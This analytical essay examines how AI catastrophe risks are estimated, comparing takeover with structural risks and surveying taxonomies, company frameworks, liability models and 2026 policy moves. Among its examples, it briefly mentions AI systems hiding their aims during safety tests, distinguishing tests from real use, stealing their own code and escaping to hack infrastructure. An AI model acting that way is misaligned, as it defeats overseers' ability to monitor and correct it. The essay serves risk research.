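The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers gives some support to both sides. Respondents gave "other scenarios" the highest median, 20%, although most of the scenarios they had in mind had no public write-up. This is hard to explain if people take a risk seriously only after a clear account of it is published. "Superintelligence" got roughly the same median as the other named scenarios, although it had received far more scrutiny.

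But a scenario without a public write-up can still be a clear story to the person who thought of it. A high answer for "other" can also be too low. The second group of students gave it 22.7%, when 61.1% would have been consistent. The organisers asked respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so the estimates for less familiar scenarios came from people who had found them worth some thought. This may have raised the estimates.

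The choice of options could also have affected the results. Three of the six options described a takeover, so someone with no opinion who divided the risk evenly would have given takeover 50%. The mean and median totals for these three options were also 50%. If splitting a category into more options makes it seem more important, a survey with one option for takeover and three for structural causes might have produced a lower share for takeover. The match with an even split may still be a coincidence, because few respondents divided the risk evenly. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options.

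Most respondents had also lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, and most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Support theory predicts that people will lower their probability for one scenario when they hear the alternatives described. But good arguments for the alternatives would also have lowered it, and in that case the change was an improvement.

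### Multiplying premises

Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can also make a well-described risk seem too small, as Rob Bensinger warned about Carlsmith's report. Suppose a forecaster cautiously sets each of six probabilities 10% lower than the evidence supports. Their product is then only 53% of what it should be (0.9⁶). If she were equally cautious about a vague risk that she estimated in one step, her estimate would be only 10% too low. She would therefore underestimate takeover more than structural risk because takeover had been described more carefully.

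Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger also pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% implied about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. He thought the world already looked like one where such a catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it.

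An experienced forecaster in the same discussion defended the method. The forecaster argued that in geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, and that after a clash between two countries they raise the probability of war too readily. Considering the probability of each further step usually makes the estimate lower and more accurate. But the longest chain this forecaster remembered evaluating had four steps, compared with Carlsmith's six.

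If stories inflate probabilities by making each event seem to follow from the last, an estimate like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of separate premises, should be less exposed to this bias than a single number from someone who has just read a vivid takeover story. Superforecasters' estimates came to 0.2% when the premises were multiplied, but 1% for the whole argument. This gap may come only from pooling several people's answers. But it could also mean that the separate questions made them too cautious, or that the story as a whole was more convincing than it should have been.

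In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or governments might ban the research. Failing that, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

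| Chance that each survival story succeeds | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | about 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues observe that people naturally call a story of destruction speculative. If so, a clear story can make a risk less believable, which is the opposite of what the critics claim. Cappelen and colleagues want people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity survives, since those explanations may be just as speculative.

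Their list may also be incomplete. They mention that one could add a row for "other survival stories" but leave it out of their calculations. If those stories had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the other four failed, the middle estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. They see no obvious reason why such additions would justify the most optimistic estimate.

### Vague risks and risks that can be checked

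A forecaster can also overestimate a vague risk because it is hard to find evidence against it. A detailed takeover story includes testable claims, such as that capable systems will hide their aims during safety tests. If repeated tests found no sign of this, the story would become less likely. But "competition will eventually lead to disaster" is compatible with almost anything that happens in the next ten years, so someone who believes it may never find a reason to lower its probability.

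Splitting a vague risk into specific pathways makes it easier to test but can inflate its estimated probability in another way. In the study of causes of death, people overestimated rare causes. The ten rarest, including botulism and tornadoes, together killed 201 people a year, but the estimates for them add up to 1,797, about nine times as many. If a critic lists ten independent structural pathways and gives each a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%. If the correct figure for each is only 0.2%, that chance should be about 2%, and few people can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% one.

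People have sometimes overestimated technological risks that are easy to picture and overlooked more gradual ones. Slovic and colleagues describe how researchers publicly raised the remote possibility of newly created organisms escaping from their laboratories. The debate grew heated, frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. With coal power, experts had long counted mining accidents among the costs but were slow to notice the damage acid rain did to forests and lakes, which built up gradually over large areas rather than happening at an obvious place and time.

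Being causally closer to catastrophe can also justify a higher probability. A catastrophe that requires two more failures is more likely than one that requires six of similar likelihood. A structural harm often has to persist, spread and withstand attempts to correct it before it becomes permanent, so a forecaster may give it a low probability because of these steps rather than through neglect.

### Attention and probability

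Researchers could concentrate on takeover even if they judged every probability correctly. Dafoe noted in a 2020 essay that someone who takes the broader perspectives may see about as much risk overall, but spread over many more scenarios. Suppose takeover is a single scenario with a 15% chance, and there are fifteen structural catastrophe scenarios with a 2% chance each, or 30% combined. If every researcher studied the most likely scenario, they would all study takeover and leave two-thirds of the risk unexamined.

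Researchers might also choose to study takeover because they know how to run experiments on it. In either case, critics could reasonably object to how the field spends its time, but this would not show that its probability estimates are wrong. The 2020 survey results fit a bias in attention better than a bias in probability estimates, because the "Superintelligence" scenario had been studied far more than the others but its median estimate was no higher.

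Biased attention to some risks could gradually bias the probabilities forecasters give them. Researchers who study takeover write more stories and arguments about it, and forecasters who read these can then recall more ways it could happen. Davidson was surprised by how convincing his own story of gradual disempowerment was, which suggests how this might work for a less familiar risk. He may have been responding to the story's coherence, or he may have found reasons he had previously missed.

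No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the stories or categories shown to AI forecasters. The summit survey of February 2026 came close by accident, because some attendees answered before reading the recommended essays on people using AI to seize power. Comparing their answers with those of attendees who had already read the essays would be an easy first test, but a weak one, since people who read the essays early may have been more worried about the subject to begin with.

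A better experiment would give every forecaster the same facts and arguments about AI, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read a detailed story about an AI takeover, another an equally detailed story about citizens permanently losing influence to governments with obedient AI, and the third no story. The stories would add no facts or arguments. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each outcome and separately divide a research budget between the two outcomes. If the stories changed only the budgets, they would have affected only attention. If they also changed the probabilities, the critics would be right that a clear story can raise an estimate without new evidence.

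Half of each group should see a questionnaire with separate rows for structural causes, and half should see one without them. This would distinguish the effect of reading a story from the effect of having those rows on the questionnaire.

The experiment would need many participants because AI forecasters disagree widely. If their answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2020 survey invited only 135 people in total. Detecting a ten-point difference would require about 35 people per group.

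Even a large effect would not show which group was closer to the truth. To find out, researchers could ask forecasters about events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, including both dramatic incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, and gradual changes, such as a government ministry letting software decide most benefit claims without human review. Forecasters would have the bias that the critics suspect, at least for near-term events, if they gave the dramatic incidents an average probability of 30% and only 15% happened, but gave the gradual changes an average of 15% and 30% happened.

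## How structural risk is handled in current reports, laws and company frameworks

A published taxonomy of AI risks can influence which causes forecasters, funders and officials consider. The best-known recent taxonomies all go beyond accidents and misuse. But the company policies that trigger action are narrower, and nearly all of them still concern what a single model might do, either for a malicious user or on its own.

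### Where the taxonomies put competition

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gave competition the most prominent place. It divided the dangers into malicious use (intentional causes), the AI race (environmental causes), organisational risks (accidental causes) and rogue AIs (internal causes).

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, at a 2023 summit. Its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discussed competition separately as a risk factor. It named four societal risk factors: competition for market share, regulation that lags behind the technology, opaque systems that make legal responsibility hard to establish, and the difficulty of tracking how people use AI. According to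 the report, companies face competitive pressure because a leading model is very expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, so the company that first releases the most capable model may capture much of the market.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the three categories but moved competition to the chapter on risk management, where they classified it as a market failure. They also moved society's dependence on a few widely used models, which had been a systemic risk in 2024, to the obstacles to managing risk. Only two systemic risks remained of the previous six, labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy, partly because the new edition covers fewer subjects. A reader who compared only the lists of risks might wrongly conclude that experts had become less worried about structural risks.

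| Taxonomy | Categories | Where competition appears | Where takeover appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | A category of its own | Rogue AIs |
| Bengio, 2024 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | A risk factor outside the categories | Malfunctions |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | A driver of structural risks | Misalignment |
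| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | An obstacle to managing risk | Malfunctions |

Treating competition as a factor avoids double counting, but a forecaster who copies the three categories into a questionnaire will leave competition out.

### Google DeepMind's reason for setting structural risks aside

Allan Dafoe and Rohin Shah helped write Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy they need. Developers can limit misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers, and misalignment by training and monitoring systems better. For mistakes, where the AI doesn't know it is causing harm, the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering such as testing. It warns that the four areas are "not a categorization", since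 they leave some risks out and can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own code.

The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets structural risks aside because they often need a bespoke approach, and because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

The need for bespoke approaches is only a moderately good reason. Structural risks do differ a great deal, since a treaty on nuclear forces would do little for people who lose their jobs. But kinds of misuse also differ a great deal. Protecting a power grid from hackers has little in common with controlling the ingredients of a biological weapon. Some structural risks also share a cause. If companies had less to gain from releasing a model early, several of these risks might shrink at once, which is why the interim report called competition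 a cross-cutting factor.

A better reason is that one developer's controls can't be enough, because the paper's definition of structural risk excludes harms that better controls on one system would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that layers of safeguards work well against accidents and misuse but may be less effective against systemic risks.

This justifies dividing the work between developers and governments, as long as someone does each part. The paper calls technical solutions "only half of the picture" and argues for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. It also explains how technical work could help regulators. A rule such as "do not help companies fix prices" is too vague to write as computer code, but a government could enforce it on AI systems if developers knew how to train them to follow vague rules reliably.

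### What "systemic" means in European law

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic", in a sense close to "structural", for risks that result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society. They point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the same word for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from 2025 that helps companies comply with the Act, singles out four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. All four fit fairly well under misuse or misalignment. A lone attacker who uses a model to design a pathogen is therefore a systemic risk in European law but a case of malicious use in the international report. If thousands of employers replace junior staff with software that works perfectly, that would count as systemic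 under the report, but it is not among the code's four.

Developers following the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to society as a whole, so a company could add a structural risk. But the Act connects systemic risk to the capabilities of particular models. Competition between developers is hard to fit into that definition because it isn't a capability of any model.

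European law addresses structural risk more through its effects than its wording. The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU to assess that model's risks, so a careful developer loses less ground to its rivals by doing so. The requirement applies whether or not the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

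### Which risks make a company act

The largest developers have their own frameworks, which consist mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security before going further. Bengio and colleagues compared the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| Framework | Categories that trigger action | What the company then does |
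|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Adds safeguards at the "High" level, and halts development at "Critical" until safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under assessment | Applies stricter standards for security and deployment |
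| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Misuse (the same weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), AI research, misalignment | Adds security and deployment safeguards |

None of these frameworks has a threshold for competition, concentration of power or people's loss of influence. Nine others in the comparison, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, also lack one. Nvidia's comes closest to addressing a wider social harm, because it covers unlawful discrimination at scale.

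The category for AI research is a partial exception, because a model that speeds up its own developer's work could intensify the race and leave governments less time to respond. But the test still concerns what the model can do, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to add safeguards or stop, not to consult rivals or a regulator.

Two of the three frameworks changed in 2026. Anthropic's new version, released in February, dropped its pledge to pause alone, so competition now affects its policy mainly as a reason not to pause. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also kept much of its research related to cybersecurity or its new model, Astra, on hold until it could meet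 a tougher security standard.

In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The two older categories, accidents and misuse, were still prominent in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recommends isolated environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" after release.

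These frameworks have to rely on something a company can measure. Testers can find out whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but no test of the model shows whether releasing it will lead a rival to rush its own work. A company could still set thresholds for how people use its products. For example, it could review its contracts with a government once its software made more than half of the decisions on benefit claims. Its sales staff would have reason to oppose such a rule, and a rival might take the contract, so this threshold would work better as law.

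### Remedies that change incentives

If a danger arises because careful developers fall behind, the remedy has to make carelessness less profitable for everyone. Liability does this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. An extension of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how large the payments would need to be.

Suppose the developer that wins the race must pay damages *D* if its AI causes a disaster, where *D* = 1 means damages equal to the value of winning. As in the simplest version of the model, nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is at its maximum and µ = 1. Winning is now worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*D*, and each of the *n* developers chooses a safety level of

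*s* = 1/*n* + *D*/(1 + *D*)

up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Damages (*D*) | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Damages must be much higher in a crowded race, because each developer has less chance of winning by being careful. But victims would often fail to collect. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, damages of 1 would deter no better than damages of 0.25 that were always collected.

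Liability is limited as a deterrent to existential risk because nobody could sue after an extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the developer before it had paid the damages. Courts would have to deter the worst outcomes by awarding large damages for lesser incidents, or the law could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that expected to pay claims would have a reason to inspect a developer before insuring it.

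Shared rules work by holding every developer to the same minimum level of safety. If two developers in the model both kept to a safety level of 0.9, the risk would fall from 50% to 10%, and each one's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Both should welcome such a rule, but either could then raise its own payoff to 0.48 by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.75, which would raise the risk to about 20%.

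Verification removes this temptation. If the penalty for getting caught is expulsion from the race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 6%. If the penalty is only a fine worth a tenth of the prize, the chance of detection must exceed about 29%. Inspections can therefore be quite imperfect as long as the penalty is severe.

Inspectors cannot directly measure how safe an AI system is. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that researchers cannot yet give firm numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm. Inspectors can more easily check how much computing power a developer used to train a model. But a limit on training alone may miss dangerous systems, because developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power each time it answers.

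A country that adopts strict rules by itself may lose companies to a more permissive one. Bengio compares this to countries that weaken their labour laws to attract business. An agreement between states would prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues mention drawbacks such as long negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to learn from countries that try different rules. These drawbacks are easier to justify for stopping a dangerous race between states than for dealing with job losses, which a government can largely address with its own taxes and welfare system.

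### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 mostly concerns each company's own conduct. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's principle that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Each signatory promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems they should not enter, which are again dangers of misuse and misalignment.

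Two provisions could affect incentives. The companies agreed to meet and establish common standards, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and without legal penalties, a signatory that breaks its promise risks little more than its reputation.

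A company's reputation matters to customers and investors, and the board committees may give safety staff more influence inside each firm. At Uber, for example, such a committee might have asked why the self-driving unit had no safety division. The accord could therefore prevent accidents even if it hardly changed the race.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the rest of the government's approach. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force", named with the government's new term for AI, to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027). Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", so the body studying the risks must also help keep the country ahead in the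 AI race. It could still recommend binding rules, particularly if it concluded that a major accident would make the country lose its lead.

### The talks between the United States and China

The talks with China deal more directly with incentives, at least in war. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue that would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

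A warning channel addresses one structural danger of a crisis, which is that an accident could start a conflict neither side wants. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A prompt call could give China a reason to wait, but only if its officials believed the explanation. The channel would not slow AI development.

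Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. It quotes the analyst Kitsch Liao, who says China's army has wanted AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries. An army that waits for human approval may decide more slowly than one that doesn't, but neither gives up an advantage if both wait. The understanding is a structural remedy in this respect, because it changes what each side can expect from the other.

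Human control over nuclear decisions is a weak safeguard so far, since neither government can see whether an officer on the other side considers a machine's advice or approves it automatically. A written agreement could at least define which decisions need a human and how long that person should have to make them. Joint exercises might then let each side observe some of the other's procedures, though both would want to hide the details of their nuclear forces.

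Neither the dialogue's stated aims nor the understanding on military decisions limits how quickly either country develops AI. The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Sharing methods for testing models could eventually make a stronger agreement possible, because two governments can't verify compliance with a common safety standard until they agree on how to measure it.
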